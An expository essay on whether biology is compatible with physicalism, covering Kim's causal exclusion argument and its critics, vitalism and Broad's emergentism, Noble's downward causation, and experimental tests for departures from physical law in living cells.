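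The argument also applies to the claim that fear causes only other higher-level states, such as a loss of appetite. Kim holds that the only way to bring about a higher-level state is to bring about a physical state on which it rests, so fear would still have to cause a physical state.

Marras and Yli-Vakkuri find a gap in Kim's argument where it moves from properties to events. Irreducibility means that the property of being afraid is not a physical property. Kim also needs the claim that the hare's fear is a different event from the state of its brain. He gets it by treating an event as a thing's having a property at a time, so that having a different property is a different event. But a token physicalist believes that the hare's fear is its brain state, so Marras and Yli-Vakkuri conclude that Kim assumes what he set out to prove.

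Kim's defenders can reasonably answer that a single event has several properties, and not all of them matter to its effects. The philosopher Ernest Sosa imagined a loud gunshot that kills someone. The shot caused the death, but its loudness played no part. If one event in the hare's brain is both a case of fear and a pattern of firing cells, we can still ask whether it moved the legs because it was fear. Nonreductive physicalists want the answer to be yes, so they cannot defend their view just by saying that the events are identical.

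### The choice Kim poses

Anyone who accepts Exclusion must conclude that the fear is identical to something physical, that it is not a cause, or that physics is incomplete.

Kim favoured identity, arguing in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* that beliefs and desires reduce to physical states and that only the felt qualities of experience do not. To reduce fear, a biologist would first define it by its role, as the state that danger produces and that leads to escape, and would then find out which physical state plays that role in hares. Kim reduces human pain and mollusc pain separately, and if fear were reduced separately in each species, no single property, fear, would make both hares and pigeons flee.

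Those who deny that fear is a cause can still use it in explanations. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit gave the example of a sealed flask that cracks as the water in it boils. Particular fast-moving molecules broke the glass, but the temperature explains the crack, because at that temperature some molecules were almost bound to break it. In the same way, fear might explain why the hare runs by guaranteeing that some suitable pattern of nerve activity was present. Biologists also accept Fisher's explanation of the sex ratio, which does not trace the actual causes. So even if Kim is right about causes, biology may still have irreplaceable explanations. But accepting his view would mean denying that fear ever makes a hare run, which would be odd.

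Those who deny that physics is complete can say that the fear has effects that the molecules alone would not have had. This view is called strong emergence, and it gives up the physicalism that nonreductive physicalists want to keep.

Philosophers also disagree about how much of biology the argument threatens. Kim spoke of mental properties as resting on "physical/biological" properties, as if biology counted as physical and was therefore safe. Brad Weslake disagrees in *Exclusion Excluded*, a chapter in the book edited by Robertson and Wilson. He argues that physics is complete with respect to biology in the same way that biology is complete with respect to psychology. If brain chemistry leaves fear with no causal role, then molecules leave fitness and function with none.

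Kim replied to this kind of objection in 1998 that wholes have powers their parts lack. A ten-kilogram table can crush something that none of its parts could crush, and its weight is as physical as an atom's. This reply preserves the causal powers of a heart's structure, which is a property of the whole organ, but it does not obviously preserve those of being a pump, a property that hearts with very different structures share. Campbell (2015), in *Does Same-Level Causation Entail Downward Causation?*, instead denies that the argument extends to every higher-level property. He sees no real tension between saying that an earlier event caused a state and saying that the state's physical base determines it.

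Kim also applied exclusion to explanations, where the argument is much weaker than it is for causes. According to *Kim on Causal Exclusion*, he wrote in 1989 that a full explanation of an event seems to exclude other "independent" explanations of it. But an explanation by fear is not independent of one by nerve cells, since the nerve cells determine the fear. Sober makes a similar point about evidence. "Smoking causes cancer" and "this ingredient of smoke causes cancer" are compatible, and the same data can support both. A finished physics would therefore give biologists no reason to drop a hypothesis they already had good evidence for. *Supervenience and Explanatory Exclusion* (McIntyre 2002) adds that the exclusion principle conflicts with Kim's own earlier work on supervenience.

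### Causes as difference-makers

List and Menzies reject Exclusion because they think that a cause is something that makes a difference. On their account, F causes G if two things are true:

- In all the most similar situations in which F is present, G is present.
- In all the most similar situations in which F is absent, G is absent.

Their main example comes from the neuroscientist Richard Andersen and his colleagues, who recorded from single nerve cells in a part of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach for things. A computer program used the recordings to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. It was right 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. The program used average firing rates, and many different sequences of firing give the same average. An intention to reach for a piece of fruit can therefore take many forms at the level of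 single cells.

If the monkey had not had that intention, it would not have reached for the fruit, so the intention made a difference. But if its cells had not fired in that exact sequence, they would probably have fired in another with the same average, and the monkey would still have reached. The exact sequence was enough to produce the movement, but it did not make a difference to whether the movement happened. In such cases the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one, which is the reverse of what Kim claimed.

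List and Menzies do not think that the higher-level state is always the cause. If a hare's escape depended on one exact pattern of firing, and the hare could be just as afraid without that pattern but would then stay still, the pattern would be the cause and the fear would not. Both are causes when fear in its actual form reliably leads to flight, the animal would not flee without fear, and it would stay still if the same fear took the nearest alternative form. They conclude that Exclusion is true of some systems and false of others, so philosophers cannot settle it by thinking about the concept of a cause.

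Jäger's *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation* raises two objections to List and Menzies's account and offers a replacement that casts doubt on whether Exclusion is false even for difference-makers. A simpler problem is that the intention goes with a distinctive average firing rate, which a physicist can define and measure. A reductionist can therefore say that this average is the difference-maker and that it is physical. List and Menzies have shown that the finest details are often not the cause, but they have not shown that the cause lies beyond physics.

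Kim's own answer was that causation is "generation, or effective production", which he thought stronger than a pattern of what would have happened otherwise. On his view, something has to make the muscles contract, and the molecules do it. List and Menzies reply that nobody has explained what production is. It cannot just mean guaranteeing the effect, because a man's taking a contraceptive pill guarantees that he will not become pregnant, but the pill is not what prevents it.

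Muscles are a problem for Kim's idea. When a nerve signal reaches a muscle cell, the cell releases calcium. The calcium makes one protein shift off the sites where it was blocking another, myosin, from gripping and pulling. The myosin already had its energy, so the signal works by removing an obstacle. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer has used this example to argue that causes need not be physically connected to their effects. If a cause had to pass on energy or a push, the hare's nerve cells would not cause its legs to move either. A notion of production strict enough to exclude the hare's fear as a cause could also exclude much of what physiologists call causes.

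Philosophers call such cases double prevention, because one event prevents another from preventing an effect. *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* uses one such case to argue that all the physical truths together do not logically entail that physics is causally complete. Closure is therefore a claim about causation as well as physics, and philosophers who disagree about causation may mean different things by it.

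### Changing the fear without changing the molecules

Woodward's interventionism provides another reply. The philosopher Helen Beebee writes that if she had to bet on one defence of higher-level causes, it would be his. It fits the way biologists test for causes. In a study published in 2009, the ecologists Michael Sheriff, Charles Krebs and Rudy Boonstra kept pregnant snowshoe hares in pens and exposed some of them to a dog for a minute or two every other day. Some of the exposed mothers bore no live young, and the young of the others were 37 per cent lighter than those of undisturbed mothers. A natural conclusion is that the mothers' fear affected their young.

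A follower of Kim can object that the dog also changed the mothers' hormones and nerve cells. The philosopher Michael Baumgartner made this objection precise, as Weslake explains. Under Woodward's definition, an intervention on fear must affect the young only through the fear. But nobody can change a hare's fear without changing its physical state, which is another cause of the young's weight. Read strictly, the definition makes an intervention on fear impossible, so fear causes nothing.

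Woodward answers that it makes no sense to demand that an experimenter hold the physical state fixed while changing something that state determines. *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels* (2014) discusses a similar, earlier argument by Lawrence Shapiro and Sober against the view, in evolutionary biology and psychology, that higher-level states are never causes. Their model was an experiment from the 1880s in which August Weismann cut off the tails of mice for several generations and found that their young still had normal tails. Weismann could change a parent's tail without changing its eggs or sperm, so his experiment could show that the tail has no effect on them. No such experiment could separate a hare's fear from its physical basis. We should hold fixed only the causes that could vary independently of the one we are testing.

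Weslake builds this into the definitions by requiring that the variables in a causal model be able to take any combination of their values. Fear and a physical state that guarantees fear cannot meet this condition together, so they never appear in the same model. A model that contains the fear therefore has no rival path from the dog to the young through the physical state, and Baumgartner's objection fails. Kim's Exclusion is then false, because the physical state can cause the effect in one model and the fear can cause it in another.

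The interventionist reply lets physicalists keep higher-level causes, but it does not help dualists, who believe that fear and brain states are separate things and that either could occur without the other. A dualist therefore has to include both in one model. If physics is complete, changing the fear in that model while holding the brain state fixed would make no difference, so the fear would not count as a cause.

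Weslake also finds a weakness in his own solution. The solution works when the physical state that causes the effect also fixes the higher-level property, but some properties, such as being a biological adaptation, also depend on things outside the animal. Whether a hare's white winter coat is an adaptation depends on the coat and on the history of selection. If we hold the history fixed and turn the coat brown, the hare loses the adaptation and foxes see it more easily, so by the interventionist's test, having an adaptation helps to hide the hare. But if we keep the coat white and change the history so that the colour is an accident, the hare is just as hard to see. Being an adaptation therefore seems to add nothing to the effect of the colour.

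Weslake gives the example of a pocket calculator. What its symbols mean depends on its circuits and on how people interpret the symbols. The same interventionist test counts this meaning as a cause of what appears on the screen, which seems wrong. He accepts that interventionists still need to explain why minds are not like calculators in this respect. In biology, we can decide case by case what a property explains. Past selection explains why hares have white coats, and the whiteness explains why foxes miss them. A hare's fear depends much less on its ancestry, so the problem does not arise for it in the same form.

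Kim had anticipated replies like these. He wrote that saying a hare would not have run without its fear only repeats our belief that fear is a cause, and does not explain how it can be one in a physical world. Woodward and Weslake do give part of the explanation by arguing that the fear is not a second thing competing with the molecules. That answers Exclusion, but it makes the fear a cause only in the sense that changing it changes what happens. Anyone who wants fear to add causal power of its own will agree with Kim that nonreductive physicalism cannot supply it.

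### Why supervenience is not enough

Both Sober's proof and Kim's argument use supervenience to express the physicalist's commitment, but supervenience alone is too weak to do this. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Mind*, one set of properties can supervene on another for quite different reasons, including logic, causal laws and metaphysical necessity. Someone who is not a physicalist can therefore accept supervenience by attributing it to a causal law.

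A biologist might believe in a special law of life under which a vital power comes into existence whenever molecules form a certain arrangement, and helps the cell divide. If the law has no exceptions, two cells cannot differ in their vital power without differing in their molecules. The vital power then supervenes on the molecules, even though the law is just the kind of extra principle that physicalists deny.

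Sober's equation holds too. Suppose the laws of physics alone would give a cell in state P a probability of 0.2 of dividing within the hour (B), and the law of life raises this to 0.9. Every cell in state P has the vital power, M, so Pr(B | P) and Pr(B | P and M) are both 0.9, and learning that the cell has M does not change the probability. Yet a physicist who used only the laws of physics would wrongly predict 0.2. The proof shows that the physical facts fix the probabilities, but not that the laws of physics do.

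A physicalist therefore has to add that the biological facts follow from the physical facts and laws alone. This means that any world with the same physical history and laws as ours, and nothing added, must contain the same living things, with the same fitness, functions and fears. Believers in the law of life will disagree, because they think a world could have our physical laws but lack that law, and there the same arrangement of molecules would not have the vital power. The condition "nothing added" is needed because physical facts cannot rule out a spirit that affects nothing physical. Howell (2019) warns that such definitions need care in how they refer to "our world". He also thinks that supervenience does not require a lowest level of reality, so physicalism could survive the discovery that particles can be divided into smaller parts without end.

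This stronger claim limits what bridge principles can be. If "these molecules make up a frightened hare" were a basic law of nature, the nonreductive physicalist would be adding the same kind of law as the believer in vital powers. So the statement must instead be true because of what fear is. Similarly, England's imaginary microbiologist supplies the concept of a bacterium but needs no new law of nature to apply it.

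Nonreductive physicalists can deny that deriving a hare's escape from the behavior of its molecules would explain what biologists want to understand about it. But they cannot hold that a hare could be afraid in one world and calm in another if the two worlds match in every physical fact and law, with nothing added to either.

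## Does anything in biology count against physicalism?

The law of life that gives cells a vital power was an invented example, but some biologists and philosophers have argued that real organisms contain a non-physical principle or obey laws that physics lacks. Since organisms consist of ordinary molecules, defenders of this view need either a result that molecules cannot explain or an argument that no physical explanation could exist. The embryologist Hans Driesch believed he had both.

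### Driesch's sea urchins

In 1888 Wilhelm Roux used a hot needle to kill one cell in each of several two-celled frog embryos. The surviving cells grew into half-embryos, and Roux concluded that each cell already had a fixed fate. Kearl's *The Potency of the First Two Cleavage Cells in Echinoderm Development* describes how Driesch tried to confirm this in 1891 by shaking two-celled sea urchin embryos to separate their cells. At first each separated cell divided as though it were still half of an embryo, but the next day Driesch found small, complete larvae. In 1910 Jesse McClendon separated the cells of frog embryos instead of killing one, and they too developed into whole embryos, so Roux's result had probably depended on the dead cell.

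Roux and August Weismann thought that nuclei receive different instructions as cells divide. Driesch tested this by squeezing embryos to move their nuclei out of their usual places. According to *Squeezing the Conditions of Specification* (Oxford University Press), nuclei that would normally have gone to the future gut ended up in the future outer layer, but the larvae were still normal. Driesch was right that the early nuclei are interchangeable.

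He then argued that no machine could build an embryo. He used "machine" to mean any arrangement of physical and chemical parts that produces a typical result.

1. If someone cuts an embryo of about a thousand cells in two, roughly along its main axis, both halves can become whole larvae.
2. Each half must therefore contain the complete machine, and so must any other piece that can develop whole.
3. These pieces overlap, so a cell at the edge of one piece lies in the middle of another, and it would have to be a different part of the machine in each.
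4. Every cell would then have to be every part of the machine, which Driesch thought absurd.

He concluded that something non-physical directs development, and he named it "entelechy", a word he took from Aristotle.

The philosopher C. D. Broad pointed out a gap in this argument in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives* (1925). He replied that even the smallest fragment of an embryo may contain an enormous number of similar microscopic structures, each very complex. Biologists later found such a structure, the genome, and nearly every cell contains a full copy of it. Cells become different because they use different genes, and which genes they use depends on materials they inherit from the egg and on signals from their neighbours.

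In sea urchins, materials at the lower end of the egg cause the protein β-catenin to build up in the cells that form there and switch on genes for the gut and skeleton. The first two divisions run from top to bottom, so each of the first four cells gets a share of both ends. A signalling protein called Nodal marks the side where the mouth will form. Nodal switches on its own gene and the gene for Lefty, a protein that spreads further and blocks Nodal. A group of cells therefore tends to end up with one region high in Nodal and the rest low, and the descendants of a separated cell can establish this pattern again. This account fits Driesch's own finding that when he cut embryos across the middle, the upper half usually got no further than a hollow ball. The embryo's parts were therefore not all alike.

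He also wanted to know how a half-sized embryo gets the right proportions. Lewis Wolpert suggested in 1969 that cells could respond to their position, and in 1970 Francis Crick worked out how a diffusing chemical might tell them what it is. Suppose that cells at one end of a row of length L keep the chemical at concentration c₀, and cells at the other end keep it at zero. At distance x along the row, the concentration settles at

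c = c₀(1 − x/L)

If cells form gut wherever the concentration is above two thirds of c₀, the gut takes up the first third of the row, however long the row is. Real embryos use more complicated signals, and biologists are still working out how some of them adjust to size. But the simple case is enough to refute Driesch, because all its cells can have the same internal machinery.

### Broad's extra laws

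Broad also objected that nobody had ever isolated an entelechy, or moved one from a living body into a corpse to see whether the corpse revived, and that it was unclear whether entelechies were in space at all. But he thought people accepted them because they saw no alternative except mechanism, the view that someone could in theory deduce an organism's behavior from how its components behave outside living things.

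According to Broad's alternative, "emergent vitalism", an organism consists only of chemical compounds, and their nature and arrangement completely determine what it does. But the law that links the arrangement to the behaviour is a basic law of nature, which could be learned only by studying organisms. Broad called laws of this kind "trans-ordinal", because they connect one level of organisation with the next. Philosophers now call such a view strong emergence. Scientists ordinarily use "emergent" in a much weaker sense. McKenzie, for example, calls a property of a system emergent if the system's parts lack it, as a single gold atom lacks the shininess of gold. Physicists can explain that shininess from the behaviour of electrons, so it doesn't count against physicalism.

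Broad took his model from chemistry. Someone who knew mechanics and the design of a clock could predict how it would run without having seen one. But in 1925 nobody could predict the properties of silver chloride from those of silver and chlorine. Broad imagined a "mathematical archangel" who could see atoms and do any calculation, and held that if chemical properties were emergent, even the archangel would have to examine a sample to learn them. He also pointed out that physicists had to learn by observation how two forces combine, so they could not assume that the rule for simple systems holds in complicated ones.

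The answer for chemistry came almost at once, in 1927, when Walter Heitler and Fritz London used the new quantum mechanics to explain why two hydrogen atoms bond. Chemists now apply the same equation, with the same rule for adding electrical forces, to hydrogen and to silver chloride, so neither needs a law of its own. The philosopher Brian McLaughlin argued in 1992 that this success ended the emergentist movement. Hilbert and Sartenaer, in *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism*, disagree and trace the decline to philosophical criticism. In 1926, for instance, Stephen Pepper argued that emergent properties must either reduce to physical ones or be independent of them, which anticipated Kim's exclusion argument. Either way, Broad lost his best example. His view of organisms could still be true, because a new law could appear first in living cells, but it now needs evidence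 from biology.

Broad offered one biological argument, that anyone who regards organisms as machines should also believe in a designer, because every machine whose history we know had one. An emergentist could instead suppose that matter tends naturally to form organisms. His argument overlooks natural selection, which can produce complicated machinery from simple things that copy themselves. But natural selection doesn't explain how the first such things arose.

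### The voltage of a heart cell

Denis Noble, the physiologist who questioned Thomas Nagel in 1998, published a computer model of the heartbeat in 1960. He has since used it to argue that causes in organisms run downwards as well as upwards. A heart cell has a voltage across its membrane, and proteins called ion channels let charged atoms through. In a simplified form of the equations, which Noble adapted from Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's work on nerves,

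C dV/dt = −Σ gₖnₖ(V − Eₖ)

dnₖ/dt = αₖ(V)(1 − nₖ) − βₖ(V)nₖ

V is the voltage and C is the amount of charge the membrane stores per volt. For each type of channel k, nₖ is the fraction that are open, gₖ is how easily ions pass when all channels of that type are open, and Eₖ is the voltage at which the flow stops. The first equation describes how the channels change the voltage. In the second, the voltage sets the rates αₖ and βₖ at which channels open and close.

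In one of Noble's simulations, a heart cell beats normally until he holds the voltage constant in the equations for the channels. The channels then stop opening and closing in rhythm. No single channel has a rhythm of its own, so the beat depends on the voltage, a property of the whole cell, acting on the cell's proteins. Noble (2010) concludes in *Biophysics and systems biology* that systems with many levels have "no privileged level of causation", a principle he calls biological relativity.

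This is a good argument against explaining the heartbeat one protein at a time. But voltage is a physical quantity, and physics explains how it moves the channels. A voltage of 90 millivolts across a membrane 4.5 nanometres thick gives an electric field of 20 million volts per metre, which pulls on charged parts of each channel. In a well-studied potassium channel from fruit flies, opening moves the equivalent of about 12 protons' charge across the membrane. If the channel were simply either open or closed, a change of 10 millivolts would multiply the odds of its being open by about

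e^(12 × 10/26.7) ≈ 90

where 26.7 millivolts is the thermal energy at body temperature divided by the charge of a proton. The physics of charges in an electric field explains how the whole membrane can affect one protein, without a trans-ordinal law.

Noble and three co-authors later gave a more general definition in *Biological Relativity Requires Circular Causality but Not Symmetry of Causation* (2019). They define upward causation as what the differential equations describe, and downward causation as how higher levels constrain the lower ones by setting many of their initial and boundary conditions. Physicalists can accept this too, because physics always needs such conditions. For example, Newton's laws determine where a planet will be next year only given its present position and speed. The membrane that sets the conditions for a channel also consists of molecules, which obey the same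 laws as the channel.

Ellis and Kopel (2019) argue in *The Dynamical Emergence of Biology From Physics* that biology differs from fundamental physics, which they regard as deterministic, because biological causes branch according to context. For example, a voltage-gated channel opens if the voltage rises and otherwise stays shut. But transistors also behave this way, and engineers design them using ordinary physics.

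The physicist Sean Carroll objects to this idea in the blog post *Downward Causation*. Its defenders sometimes point to a snowflake, whose overall shape limits where new water molecules can settle. Carroll replies that the equations for the atoms are already complete, with as many equations as unknowns. If the snowflake's shape added another influence, there would be more conditions than unknowns, and in general no solution could satisfy them all. He thinks this is what philosophers mean by the exclusion argument. Carroll considers people, fluids and atoms all real, but he thinks it is a mistake to mix two vocabularies, for instance by asking what effect feelings have on protons.

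Carroll's argument works against anyone who accepts the equations and then adds a further influence. It doesn't work against Broad, who would deny that the equations for atoms in simple systems are complete in a living cell. Carroll's ban on mixing vocabularies is also too strict, since Hodgkin and Huxley mixed them when they used an electronic device, the voltage clamp, to hold a nerve's voltage at a chosen value and measured how the flow of ions responded.

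Woodward's *Downward Causation and Levels* bases a harmless account of downward causation on that experiment. On this account, a higher-level variable causes a lower-level one if intervening on the first reliably changes the second, however the intervention arranges the underlying parts. The two variables must also be distinct, meaning that an experimenter could in principle set each independently. Voltage and channel activity pass this test because researchers can hold the voltage fixed while altering the channels, but saying "hello" and saying it loudly fail because nobody can say "hello" loudly without saying it.

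Woodward agrees with critics that a whole cannot cause the behaviour of its own parts in the way a body of water might be thought to move one of its molecules, because causes and effects are variables, not things. He also answers the worry that causation in the heart cell is circular. *The principles of systems biology* calls the interaction between cell and channels simultaneous, but Woodward points out that channels take a little time to respond to a change in voltage. The voltage at one moment therefore affects the channels slightly later, and they affect the voltage later still.

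### Functions that nobody could list in advance

Some fish have a swim bladder, a gas-filled sac that helps them float at a chosen depth. It evolved from a simple lung. The biologist Stuart Kauffman has often used this example to argue that nobody could have listed all the functions a lung might acquire. The swim bladder also created an opportunity for other species. A parasitic worm now lives in the swim bladders of eels, although selection did not shape the bladder to house worms.

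*No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* (Longo, Montévil and Kauffman, 2012) turns this into an argument against reductionism. To predict how a system will change, a physicist first specifies its phase space, the set of all states it could be in, and then writes equations for how the system moves through it. For a planet, the space consists of positions and momenta. Longo and colleagues argue that the relevant variables in evolution are traits and their functions, which keep changing in ways nobody could state beforehand. Without a fixed space, they conclude, there can be no equations of motion for evolution, so no law entails its course. They say a swim bladder "enables" the worm's way of life rather than causing it.

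They add that the universe has not had time to try every possibility. A protein of 200 amino acids has 20²⁰⁰, or about 10²⁶⁰, possible sequences. If each of the universe's roughly 10⁸⁰ particles had made one protein in every Planck time (about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds) since the Big Bang, they would have made about 10¹⁴¹. At that rate, trying every sequence would take about 10¹¹⁹ times the age of the universe, far more than the 10³⁹ that Longo and colleagues mention. Which proteins exist therefore depends on history.

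But the positions and momenta of the atoms also form a phase space, and that space does not grow when a lung becomes a swim bladder, because it already included both arrangements of atoms. Nobody could list in advance how biologists would later group those arrangements by function. Longo and colleagues answer that atomic states are the wrong variables for biology, a claim that a nonreductive physicalist would accept. They also stress that some mutations depend on quantum events that nobody can predict. Quantum physics still assigns probabilities to such events, and Sober's causal completeness requires only that the physical facts fix the probabilities.

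John Conway's Game of Life shows that a system can follow a complete law even when nobody can list its outcomes. It is a grid of squares that switch on and off according to one fixed rule about their neighbours. Some patterns can carry out any computation, so no algorithm can decide, for every starting pattern, whether all the squares will eventually be off. Yet the rule determines every step. Similarly, having no method for listing future biological functions limits what people can state or predict, but leaves open whether physics governs what happens. Longo and colleagues come close to accepting this, because they allow that there could be an ultimate physical account of a heart once it has evolved.

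### Laws that favour life and mind

Thomas Nagel distinguished two forms of antireductionism in 1998, and he went further in *Mind and Cosmos* (2012). There he argued that physics and natural selection cannot account for consciousness, reason and objective value. He also found it hard to believe that chemical accidents produced the first living things in the time available. He suggested, without appealing to a designer, that there may be teleological laws, which make some outcomes more likely because of what they lead to.

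If the physical laws fixed the probability of every event, a teleological law of the kind Nagel proposed could only repeat or contradict them. Suppose physics gives two reactions in a pool an equal chance, and only one is a step towards life. A teleological law might raise that reaction's probability from 0.5 to 0.6. In 1,000 trials, a chemist would then expect to see it about 600 times rather than 500, while chance alone would usually shift the count by only about 16. Nagel did not say where such a bias might appear or how large it would be, so his proposal makes no testable prediction.

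Sober replied to Nagel that a good theory need not show that a remarkable event was likely. Brian Leiter and Michael Weisberg objected that Nagel was attacking a kind of reductionism most philosophers had already abandoned. The biologist H. Allen Orr pointed to the millions of species of bacteria, fungi and plants that show no sign of having minds, which would be strange if evolution tended towards mind.

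Nagel is right that nobody knows how life began. But nobody knows how probable it was either, so this gap doesn't show that it was unlikely. Most of his argument rests on consciousness and reason, and even readers who find it persuasive there have little reason to expect new laws at work in bacteria.

### Goals as evidence for idealism or a wider science

Recent writers have tried to draw similar conclusions from cells and tissues that seem to pursue goals, as Levin's planarians do. Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026) defend "biological idealism" in *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*, a paper mainly about whether AI can be conscious. On this view, experience is fundamental, and a living body is how an individual subject appears from the outside. One of their objections to physicalism is that it cannot account for the top-down causation that Levin and others find in living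 cells.

If that causation is the kind Woodward describes, physicalism can account for it. Bekkers and Ciaunica also accept that physics correctly describes how nature behaves, and that we cannot choose between the rival views by observation alone. A planarian that regrows two heads is therefore no more evidence for idealism than for physicalism. Their stronger argument concerns consciousness and doesn't depend on tissues having goals.

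In *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025), Abramsky, Banzhaf, Levin and colleagues make a more moderate case. They accept that life has a physical basis but want to extend the usual scientific framework, because organisms refer to themselves and change their own rules. They distinguish the "natural time" of physics, in which only the present exists, from "representational time", which includes a past and a future and appears with life. An organism that remembers and predicts can do things that would not otherwise happen.

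This is true, but physics does not need a new kind of time to explain memory. The methyl groups on the receptors of *E. coli* record how much food was around a few seconds ago and affect how the bacterium swims now. Von Neumann showed how a machine can contain a description of itself without an endless regress. The tools that Abramsky and colleagues recommend, including algorithms that modify themselves, would give scientists new ways to model organisms without changing the laws that molecules obey.

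### What would count as evidence

The clearest evidence against physicalism would be a measured departure from known physical law that occurs only in living cells. If a new force also acted on rocks, physicists would revise their theories and physicalism would survive. Broad's view requires a law that applies only to matter arranged as it is in living things, so experiments on simple systems, including those in particle colliders, cannot rule it out, and researchers have to look inside organisms.

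One early test was whether animals obey conservation of energy. In the 1890s Max Rubner measured the heat given off by dogs in a chamber and found that it matched the energy released by their food to within about one per cent. Biologists can now make similar comparisons for single molecules. The motor protein kinesin carries cargo along fibres in the cell in steps of 8 nanometres, against forces of up to about 6 piconewtons. Each step therefore does at most about 48 × 10⁻²¹ joules of work, and the ATP molecule that powers it releases roughly 80 × 10⁻²¹ joules or more. A motor that consistently did more work than its fuel allowed would conflict with known physics.

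Some apparent departures from physical law turned out to have ordinary explanations. In 2001 Pascal Martin, James Hudspeth and Frank Jülicher showed that the sensory hairs of a bullfrog's ear violate a standard relation between how much something jiggles at random and how it responds to a push. That relation holds only for systems at equilibrium, and the hair cells were not at equilibrium because they were using energy to move.

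Researchers have also tested for a bias toward mutations an organism needs, which a teleological law might produce. In 1943 Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück grew separate cultures of *E. coli* and then exposed each to a virus. If the virus had prompted resistant mutations, similar cultures should have had similar numbers of resistant cells. In one set of 20 cultures, 11 had none and one had 107. The mutations had therefore arisen by chance before the virus arrived, and a cell that mutated early left many resistant descendants.

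In 1988 John Cairns and colleagues reported an apparent exception. Bacteria with a damaged gene for using lactose seemed to repair it more often when lactose was their only food. Other researchers later found mutations in unrelated genes of the same starving cells. They explained the effect by how these cells copy, repair and multiply their DNA, though they disagreed about the details.

Heart cells provide a more direct test of Broad's idea that components may behave differently in a living whole. Researchers can pull off a tiny patch of a heart cell's membrane and study the channels in it. Some calcium channels stop working within minutes of leaving the cell, as Broad might have predicted. But researchers have largely restored them by supplying ATP and a protein from the cell's interior, so the channels stopped working because they lost contact with particular molecules, not because they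 left a living whole.

Nobody has shown that anything inside a cell departs from physical law. The evidence that cells obey physical law is strongest for energy and for single proteins, where researchers can compare a measurement with an exact prediction. It is weaker for whole cells, because even the best simulation of a minimal cell takes most of its reaction rates from experiments. A small departure that occurred only in the intact cell could be hidden in those measured rates. To find it, researchers would have to calculate the rates from physics alone and compare them with the rates in the living cell.
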